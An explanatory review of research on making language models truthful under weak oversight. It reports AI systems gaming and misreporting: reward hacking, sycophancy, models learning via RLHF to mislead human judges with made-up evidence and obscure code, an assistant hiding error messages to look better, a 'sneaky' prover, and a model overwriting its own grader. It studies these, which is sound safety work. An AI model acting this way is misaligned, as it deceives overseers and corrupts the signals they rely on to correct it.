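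Two of the methods were the ones Irpan and colleagues compared. The other five have the faulty model generate new training answers. For example, one samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average probability per word, and another has the model revise its own draft. Africa and Mani then trained the model on each method's answers.

The sycophancy fault came from arithmetic training examples in which a user proposed a correct greatest common divisor and the model confirmed it. At test time, users proposed wrong ones, such as 8 for 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6), and the researchers counted how often the model agreed. The other faults were reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on narrow bad examples), and reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

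| Fault | Runs | Share in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Misleading patterns | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

(The paper gives a total of 602 runs, although these four counts add up to 682.)

The effects differed greatly by fault. Matching activations reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by 55 points on average, but reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 and raised it by 19 points on average. Training on clean answers cut reward hacking by 49 points and raised sycophancy by 10, though the sycophancy result could be due to chance.

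Africa and Mani think the explanation is that reward hacking is brittle and sycophancy is stable. They compared training answers to the same prompts from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Reward-hacking answers took many forms, such as guessing the test cases or repeating a question to inflate a count, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise. A method that rewards agreement would therefore tend to reduce reward hacking but preserve sycophancy.

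This seems to contradict the improvement that Irpan and colleagues found. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Consistency training reinforces what a model already says on clean prompts and spreads it to wrapped ones. Ordinary models usually answer clean prompts without sycophancy, so training spreads good behaviour. The models with an induced fault were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so training spread the sycophancy instead.

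The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. In the example Africa and Mani give, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no opinion to endorse, so it isn't obvious what a sycophantic answer would be. Perhaps the model answered in the same validating style, and the style then carried over to prompts that did contain an opinion.

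One of their comparisons is encouraging for commercial models. Among the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions, which had learned only to predict text before the researchers gave them the fault. In the instruction-tuned versions, it changed sycophancy by only −0.2 points. Africa and Mani attribute this protection to RLHF, but the instruction-tuned versions also had other training, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

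Training models on one of their own answers per prompt, with no scoring or selection, reduced reward hacking by 7 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Having the model revise its own drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Training on its own answers may therefore be enough to weaken a brittle fault such as reward hacking, while something in the selection or revision strengthens sycophancy. Choosing answers with an outside reward model also raised sycophancy, so the problem isn't specific to consistency.

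All the faults were artificial, and other language models judged many of the answers. The results are good evidence that consistency training can strengthen a fault a model already has, but weaker evidence about how often this would happen in normally trained models. Gautam, Africa and colleagues found that such models mostly improved.

### Answers that help predict other models' answers

Asking different models seems to solve only part of the problem of a single model repeating its own mistake. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), which combined the answers of three small open models, found that mixing model families made their errors more diverse and their agreement more informative. It also points out that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. Models trained on similar text can share a misconception, and only one of them may have learned the answer to a specialized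 question.

Rewarding simple agreement would teach the one well-informed model to give the common wrong answer. Peer prediction, a technique that economists developed for surveys and crowdsourcing, tries to avoid this by rewarding information. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several participant models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, predicts their answers. For each pair of participants, the expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, before and after reading the source's answer. The source earns

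ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If reading the source raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the source scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the source scores about −0.69. Each participant takes each role in turn, and its total is the sum of its scores as a source.

The score doesn't require the two answers to match. A participant that works through a tricky problem correctly may show where others are likely to go wrong, so its answer can help the expert predict their mistakes. An answer that contains the mistake is less help in predicting a correct one.

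One of Qiu and colleagues' two guarantees assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Then, if everyone else is honest, nobody can expect to gain by being dishonest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Here "honest" means reporting one's own answer unchanged, whether or not it is true.

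The shared prior is unrealistic, as Qiu and colleagues admit, so their other guarantee lets priors differ. It holds approximately if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16(I + L)/ε) · ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

The parameter I limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, L limits how far priors differ, and A is the number of possible answers. ε is the most anyone could gain by dishonesty, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 1, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment succeeded with four participants and one expert, too few for the theorem to guarantee that result.

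In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To restore the accuracy, they first scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. They then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 across 85 subjects, and the scoring did not use the answer key.

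This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than asking the small expert, or a 7-billion-parameter model, to judge the answers directly. A judge too weak to tell whether a hard problem has been solved can apparently still tell whether one answer makes another less surprising. In related tests with honest and deceptive participants, the advantage over direct judging was greatest when the participants were much larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer makes less difference to its prediction.

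The recovery is limited evidence about truth, because three of the four copies were honest and the deceptive model could answer more accurately before its deceptive training. When Qiu and colleagues applied the same training to ordinary models, it seemed to have little effect. Peer prediction restored answers that the deceptive training had suppressed, which is different from correcting answers the model had learned wrongly.

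The method can also fail when honest participants aren't in the majority. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half or more of the participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher. The theorems cover the case where one participant departs from honesty, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

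The relationship between scores and accuracy also varied by field. Across subjects within a field, average scores rose with average accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80), biology (0.82) and physics (0.75). The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' priors differ more outside the sciences. Alternatively, models may share misconceptions most often in general knowledge, in which case a false answer would predict other false answers well.

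### Answers that are more common than expected

The reward that Mytsyk and colleagues used, for surprisingly common answers and accurate predictions, is a relative of peer prediction called the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys on subjective questions. In their groups of 64 responses to a question, a response that gives answer k earns

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + the sum over answers j of xⱼ · ln(qⱼ / xⱼ)

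where x is an answer's actual share of the group, y is the geometric mean of the group's predictions for it, and q is this response's own prediction. The left-hand part is the reward for the answer and the sum is the reward for the prediction. The sum is at most zero, which it reaches when q matches x.

Suppose a user presses a false view, and 60% of the responses agree with it while 40% give the true answer. A reward for matching the majority would favour the false view. But if every response had included a prediction of a 75/25 split, the true answer would score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and the false one ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Both answers would get the same score for their predictions, so training would favour the true answer even though fewer responses gave it.

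This works only if the predictions are good. If every response had predicted that only 40% would go along with the user, the false answer would earn ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, and training would favour sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues expected something like this early in training, before the predictions became accurate. Sycophancy did rise temporarily in four of the five runs that used parts of this reward, but they ran each version only once, so they can't rule out noise.

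Mytsyk and colleagues treat each response as an agent with a private opinion drawn from the model's underlying belief. Holding an opinion is some evidence that others hold it too, and people who don't hold it tend to underestimate how common it is. Honest opinions are therefore more common, on average, than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group, a response that simply follows the user gets a lower reward on average than one that reports its own opinion. They don't prove that training on this reward will reduce sycophancy, and they note that a group in which everyone reports the opposite of their opinion would get the same reward as an honest one.

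The fall in answer changes from 23% to 4% came from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Of four other small models, only Phi-3 showed a significant drop on the same true-or-false questions, and only when the prompt also asked for a prediction. The researchers had to choose the Phi-3 checkpoint by hand, using the correct answers, because later checkpoints gave the same answer whether or not the user stated an opinion. In a separate test with five turns of pressure, all five models held their positions longer on average, but the gain was significant for only three.

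When trained without the reward for accurate predictions, SmolLM3 ended up always giving the same answer, and its accuracy on the validation questions fell to about 50%. Its sycophancy score still improved under one of the two test prompts, because it never changed its answer under pressure. Training with only the prediction reward reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did, although the prediction reward doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, so the method may work for reasons other than those in their proofs.

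They also tried other rewards from the same family. One that gives more reward for matching a rare answer reduced sycophancy about as much. Two that reward agreement regardless of rarity had no significant effect. They conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers causes the reduction, but with four mechanisms and one dataset they can't rule out other explanations, such as how noisy each reward is.

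That premium depends on some disagreement within the group. If all 64 responses recommend antibiotics for a cold and predict with full confidence that the others will too, every response scores zero and training does not change the answer.

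## Whether raters can check what they reward

Comparing a model's answers with each other can't expose an error that the model repeats every time, so somebody has to check the answer itself. An invented example shows how many errors raters may need to catch.

Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. If it says so, it earns 0.3 points. If it guesses, it has a 20% chance of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, and so does a wrong one when the rater misses the error. If raters catch a share c of the wrong answers and give them nothing, a guess earns on average

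0.2 + 0.8 · (1 − c) = 1 − 0.8c

The average reward for guessing falls below the 0.3 for admitting ignorance only when c, the share of errors raters catch, is above 87.5%. Raters who catch three errors in four would still teach the model to guess. If a caught error instead loses the model 1 point, the average becomes 1 − 1.6c, and admitting ignorance earns more once raters catch more than about 44% of errors.

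The penalty stops working if the model learns to hide its errors. If raters catch only 30% of the wrong guesses, a guess earns 0.52 despite the penalty, so it matters whether training makes errors harder to catch.

### Whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge answers that two small open models gave before and after training. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems. The researchers knew which answers were right because careful readers with no time limit had settled the reading questions, and each programming problem came with a full set of unit tests (small checks that code gives the correct output).

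For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programming, a solution received the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

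Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in answers that people judged correct | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
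|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The best-known results are the rises of 24.1 points in reading and 18.3 points in programming. People approved of more answers after training, although accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases.

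In the payoff example with a penalty, raters had to catch about 44% of errors for the penalty to work. With the task-specific reward model, readers rejected or were unsure about 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards, so a penalty that was large enough at the start would have become too small. In programming, the rate fell from 70% to 52%, and the same penalty would still have worked.

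The judges put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. Wen and colleagues found other explanations in the answers. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but afterward the made-up evidence was more relevant and the arguments were internally consistent. The programs written after training had more tangled logic and fewer of the errors people look for first. One of them passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the full set.

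Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Accuracy rose, and the models' wrong answers fooled people much less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the effect.

### What the reward model could see

Three researchers who had planned to build on this work later reviewed its code and published their objections. They found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. They saw the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could judge how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it. (An appendix to the paper lists these inputs, but the reviewers object that the authors never present the missing passage as a design choice.)

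The model being trained couldn't see much of each passage either. The code cut passages to their first 482 tokens, or word pieces, when the average passage had about 5,000. The reviewers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model that guessed on these questions and answered the rest correctly would be right about 57% of the time, so it's not surprising that accuracy stayed near 50%. When the reviewers reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

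They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose. In the original set-up, the reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly.

This rerun covers only one of the three cases in the table, and no people judged the answers, so it can't show whether the answers would have misled people. The reviewers also changed several things at once. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, because the old one couldn't read a whole passage. They had it reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions to treat quotations as trustworthy only if they matched the passage word for word.

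Another run used the new model and instructions but kept the old restrictions on the passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore seems to explain most of the gain in accuracy. Either the newer model or the new instructions had already removed the conflict between reward and accuracy.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. The reward model didn't see the article because it was meant to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They added that many developers shorten texts in training to save computing power. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving. They still consider it unintended that the model misled human judges, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

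The reply reasonably defends studying weak judges, but this judge was weaker than the people it was meant to represent. Someone with three minutes can look up a quotation or search for a name, and so may catch a model that invents evidence, which a reward model without the passage can never do. The reviewers also point out that judges in the earlier work Wen and colleagues cite as precedent had other help, including a tool that marked genuine quotations and, in some versions, an opposing argument.

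Access to the evidence could explain both sides' results. Training made the model more persuasive when neither it nor its judge could see the evidence, and more accurate when both could. This supports the oversight view's claim that how the judging is set up matters. But neither experiment isolates the effect of the judge's access, because the model's access to the passage changed too. A cleaner test would give the model the whole passage every time and vary only how much of it the judge can see.

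The reading model also couldn't abstain under this design. It had to pick an option and argue for it even when its part of the passage didn't contain the answer, so in those cases it could do little except guess and make the guess sound convincing.

The programming result is better evidence that training can teach a model to get past human checks. The experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the model could read most problems in full, and the reviewers would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, but they question how often this happens in ordinary training with paid raters.

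### When the judge sees only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) derived what RLHF rewards when the judge sees only part of what an assistant did. In their model, the judge imagines the events that could have produced what they saw, scores each possibility, and averages the scores, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. This average is the apparent value, and the score the judge would give after seeing everything is the true value. With unlimited data, RLHF trains a policy to maximize apparent value.

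The gap between the two is overestimation when the apparent value is higher and underestimation when it is lower. Averaged over everything a policy does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Now compare the policy with the highest true value to the one with the highest apparent value, and suppose that neither is best on both counts. The better-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the left-hand side is larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always look the same to the judge. They give the two outcomes names:

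- **Deceptive inflation**: the judge overestimates the policy more than they would the best policy, and it looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification**: the judge underestimates the policy less, but the policy achieves this by doing something that lowers its true value.

A small example, adapted from theirs with invented numbers, shows deceptive inflation. An assistant tries to install a program, and the judge sees only a log. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 5 points, a failure with a visible error message is worth −1, and not trying is worth 0. A failure whose error message the assistant has hidden is worth −2, because the user will take longer to discover it.

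If the assistant hides nothing, its attempts are worth 2 points on average, and they look worth 2 to the judge. If it suppresses error messages, they are worth only 1.5, but a failure then leaves an empty log, which could also mean that the assistant never tried. If the judge thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of being a hidden failure, the log looks worth −0.4, and the attempts look worth (5 − 0.4)/2, or 2.3. Training will therefore favour hiding the errors. Honesty would look better only to a judge who put that chance above 50%.

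Overjustification happens when the judge is too suspicious. Suppose another program always installs successfully but leaves an empty log, and the judge thinks there's only a 60% chance that it worked. The success is worth 5, but the judge values it at 3. The assistant can prove success by printing a long log, but the judge would prefer not to read it, so the value falls to 4. Since 4 looks better than 3, training favours the long log. In written answers, the equivalent might be a reply that buries a simple fact under citations and working to satisfy a sceptical rater.

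Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, illustrates both with a child cleaning the house in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who wants to go and play might sweep the dirt under the furniture. Or the child might carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice the cleaning, even though this route takes longer and interrupts their television. Emmons adds that the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't depend on what the assistant is thinking, since trial and error can produce the behaviour.

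If answers are simply right or wrong and the judge is always certain, average overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted. The rise in accepted errors that Wen and colleagues measured is therefore close to inflation in Lang and colleagues' theory, although Wen's judges were limited more by time than by access. The theory also assumes a judge who reasons consistently from what is visible and knows that some information is missing. Real raters are often less careful, so the theory probably understates the problem.

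Developers might correct for the missing information if they knew what the judge believed. In an early robotics experiment, people watching a video rewarded a simulated hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the viewers believed could infer that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, and reward real grasps from then on. In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, but a version with an accurate model of the judge's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck. Even with a perfect model of the judge's beliefs, the feedback can be ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so developers can't tell from the ratings how the judge would value each case.

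Specifying a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events isn't practical. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, simplify the task by describing beliefs in terms of features, such as how correct the rater thinks a proof is. They suggest adapting large AI models to supply these features, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested the proposal. Even with these features, a developer who learned that a rater approved an answer because it seemed true would know to reward true answers, but not which answers are true.

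### Quoted evidence

A more direct remedy is to show raters the evidence. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a DeepMind model, GopherCite, to follow each answer with a quotation from a web page. The system sent the question to Google Search, gave the model the resulting pages, and forced each quotation to match a page word for word. A rater then had to read only a sentence or two to see whether the evidence supported the answer.

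Raters marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from about 33,000 of these comparisons. The best versions of GopherCite gave answers that were both plausible and supported to 80% of a set of factual questions, using best-of-64, and to 67% of a set of questions that asked for explanations, using best-of-16. A model that had only imitated good examples, and gave a single answer to each question, did so for 50% of the factual questions and 36% of the others.

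GopherCite also used the reward model's scores to decide when to reply "I don't know." When it gave that reply to the 30% of questions whose answers scored lowest, its success rate on the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. The researchers chose the score threshold, so GopherCite didn't have to learn from rewards when to say "I don't know."

These figures measure support, which isn't the same as truth. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. Under different instructions, raters compared the answers, without the quotations, to lists of correct and incorrect ones, and judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The original model, without quotations, scored 21.2%. It was truthful more often than GopherCite (31.0% to 22.4%) but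 informative less often.

GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, quoting the company's slogan, and that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, quoting a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the errors. But requiring a supporting quote also favoured false answers. Hardly anyone writes a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, so the model has little to quote for the true answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use 10% of their brains, because there are pages that debunk it.

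A genuine quotation may also fail to support the claim. Suppose a model says that antibiotics shorten colds and quotes a medical page: "Patients who took antibiotics recovered two days sooner." But the page is about a bacterial infection. GopherCite's raters and reward model were given only the quotation and title from the page, so neither could reliably have caught this. The quotation might also come from a study that several others failed to reproduce. Menick and colleagues acknowledge cherry-picking and unreliable sources as limits, and suggest that an opposing model could search for evidence against the claim.

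*WebGPT* (2021) describes a similar system built on GPT-3. Menick and colleagues explain that it learned to search repeatedly and collect several quotations, whereas GopherCite only passed the user's question to a search engine and gave one quotation. Several quotations can support a longer argument, though the model still chooses which passages the rater sees. Showing raters the whole page would prevent this but take up the time that quotations were meant to save. Automated source checking could do some of this reading.

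### Answers written to be checked

Evidence is of little use if the rater can't follow the reasoning that connects it to the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained for legibility, which they define as reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Their method uses a small model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a reader with limited ability, and repeats three steps:

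1. Train the verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Train a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.

The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so it has to rely on something other than a confident style. To earn its reward, the helpful prover must give a correct solution that a weaker model can confirm.

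During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time to check solutions also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although they had taken no part in the training. This is encouraging for the oversight view because it suggests that an automatic judge that needs little compute can teach a model to write solutions that people can check. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, the model's programs became harder to read as it learned to get past its judge.

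But people became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions. The training that taught one prover to make the truth easy to confirm also taught the other to make errors harder to find. The provers differed because step 2 rewards only correct solutions, which requires problems with known answers. If developers rewarded a model for satisfying the verifier on questions without known answers, they couldn't tell which of the two provers they were training, and neither could a user reading a clear solution. Legibility training can help a rater find an error that is visible on the page, but not a false premise that the rater also believes.

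### Critics that point out flaws

Critics help the rater read an answer without changing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes in full an early example, the OpenAI summarization project that encouraged Leike. The researchers trained models to imitate written criticism. The models' critiques exposed both accidental flaws and flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead. These misleading summaries are closer to what a policy might produce if training rewarded it for hiding errors.

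Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Their own summaries were also harder to criticize, but on most tasks their critiques improved more, so they were better at finding flaws in their own work. Recursive reward modelling depends on this trend, but the result comes from 2022 models.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer code, where raters need more help. They used RLHF to train critic models that describe problems in a program in ordinary language. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. Without that second result, the preference figure would be weak evidence, because people can prefer a critique, like an answer, for sounding thorough.

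McAleese and colleagues then ran the critics on ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", and found hundreds of errors. Most of these tasks didn't involve code, so they were outside the area the critics had trained in. The result is direct evidence that raters had approved faulty answers in a commercial system's training data, and that a second check with better tools could find some of them, though it doesn't give an error rate.

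Critics also report bugs that don't exist. In the payoff example with a 1-point penalty, suppose raters wrongly reject a share f of right answers. A model that knows the answer then earns an average of 1 − 2f for giving it. When f is 35%, this average is 0.3, the same as for saying "I don't know". If f is any higher, training would teach the model to say "I don't know" even when it knows the answer. A critic that finds more real errors could therefore make the reward worse if raters believe too many of its false ones.

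Pairing critics with people seems to reduce this problem. In McAleese and colleagues' tests, teams of contractors and critics caught about as many bugs as critics alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. As in Leike's example, a contractor can often confirm a reported bug quickly. An objection to a historical or medical claim may take much longer to settle, and a hurried rater might side with whichever model sounds more certain. Teams may therefore do worse in other fields than they did on code.

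These critics were trained with RLHF, which gave them some incentive to write objections that people find convincing. They may also detect a flaw without explaining it, as the models in the summary project did. The rater then sees an answer with no objection and is likely to trust it more than if there had been no critic.

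## Tests, proof checkers and search as graders of truth

A critic still leaves the decision to a rater, but a proof checker, unit test or search can produce the reward without one. If the tool's verdicts are right, training rewards answers for being correct rather than for matching someone's beliefs, and the approval view's argument no longer applies to those questions.

Each tool compares the answer with something people have supplied: a formal statement, an answer key, a set of tests or a collection of web pages. A pass shows only that the answer agrees with that material. Proof checkers come closest to establishing truth, but they cover the fewest of the questions people ask. Search covers many more questions but provides much weaker evidence that an answer is true.

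### Turning a check into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces RLHF's reward model with a checking program. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such programs. The policy answers the same question several times, and the program gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to

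(r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a normalized reward of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

Suppose the program passes a share a of wrong answers and fails a share b of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so being right is worth

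J = 1 − a − b

On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model grading the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

As long as J is above zero, random errors mostly just slow learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 5% to 72% accuracy even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and it reached 76% with correct rewards. Another model, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Errors that follow a pattern can be much worse. When a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded the word "python", the trained model got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker. The truth view's assumption that errors are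 unpredictable therefore matters as much for programs as for raters.

### Proof checkers and the question asked

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. A proof that passes shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the statement's own assumptions, but not that the formal statement matches the question somebody asked.

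Small details of a formal language can change what a statement means. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so the rule a − b + b = a is false for them. For example, 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 instead of 2. Someone who chose the wrong type of number would turn a true statement into an unprovable one.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such faults in five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. Automatic checks on about 10,000 problems produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the computer could certify a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that can't all be true. The totals count some problems several times because the variants overlap, so they aren't an error rate.

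Some mistakes in formal statements make a problem too easy. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a weaker version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal statement didn't match what he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. The proof was valid, so a model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts would have received the full reward for it.

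Bugs in the surrounding software can also let a false proof through. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on a command that reported success even though the kernel hadn't checked a finished proof. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Checking that a formal statement faithfully translates the original problem is harder than checking its proof. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested several ways to check the translation. One test set was the original release of ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, in which an earlier audit had labelled 204 of 367 formal statements unfaithful to the original wording. Of the statements that GPT-5.5 accepted as faithful, 14.8% were unfaithful. Combining GPT-5.5 with a translation back into English, numerical tests and a search for empty or contradictory statements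 cut this share to 9.2%, but raised the share of faithful statements rejected from 8.0% to 14.7%.

A formal proof may also borrow results that nobody has proved in Lean. In *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the researchers had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours looking for a way to exploit the results they had borrowed from the literature. It found two wrong claims. One did not match the published result, and the other correctly translated a published statement that was wrong. The researchers then began to replace the borrowed results with formal proofs.

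For a carefully stated theorem, a proof checker comes close to grading by truth instead of by a rater's belief. But preparing the statements takes work. Mei and Douglas report that formalizing about 1,000 entries from a reference work on mathematical functions took two person-months, even with AI agents doing much of it. Most questions that people ask a chatbot, such as whether antibiotics shorten colds, have no formal version.

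### Answer keys

An answer key covers more questions. A program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with one recorded in advance. A pass shows only that the two answers match, not that the key is right or that the reasoning was sound. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses will pass half the time.

Checkers that use simple matching rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, these checkers recognize 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where there are more ways to word the same answer.

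Developers can have a language model compare the answers instead, but this brings back a judge that can be fooled. Some models approve an answer that consists only of a colon. In one training run with such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept.

The key can also be wrong. In one study, researchers collected answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were right, because the keys were incomplete or the matching had failed. A key still has one advantage over a rater's verdict because its author can spend an hour on a question that a rater must settle in three minutes. But if the author believes that antibiotics shorten colds, every correct answer on that point will lose reward.

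### Unit tests

A program that passes a set of unit tests works on the inputs tried but may fail on others. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, by a factor of 80, many programs that had passed turned out to be wrong, and models' measured success fell by up to 19% to 29%.

Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model must repair real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, not counting any faults in the 362 problems left out of the audit. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar collection, were broken. Tests in SWE-bench Verified can also accept wrong solutions. An automated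 attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5% of the tasks it tried.

Both collections are evaluation sets, so these faults distort a model's score without changing the model. If the tests were used as a reward, the same faults would affect what the model learns. If a test rejects every correct solution the model tries, all the answers in the group score zero, and the model learns nothing from solving the problem. If a test accepts only solutions that use a function name the instructions never mentioned, training rewards guessing the name. If a test accepts a wrong repair, training makes that repair more likely.

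An overly generous test does more harm if the policy can learn to exploit it. In one experiment, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but made almost no difference to accuracy on other problems, and the inflation didn't grow over 800 training steps. In another, a small model that could overwrite its grading program ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

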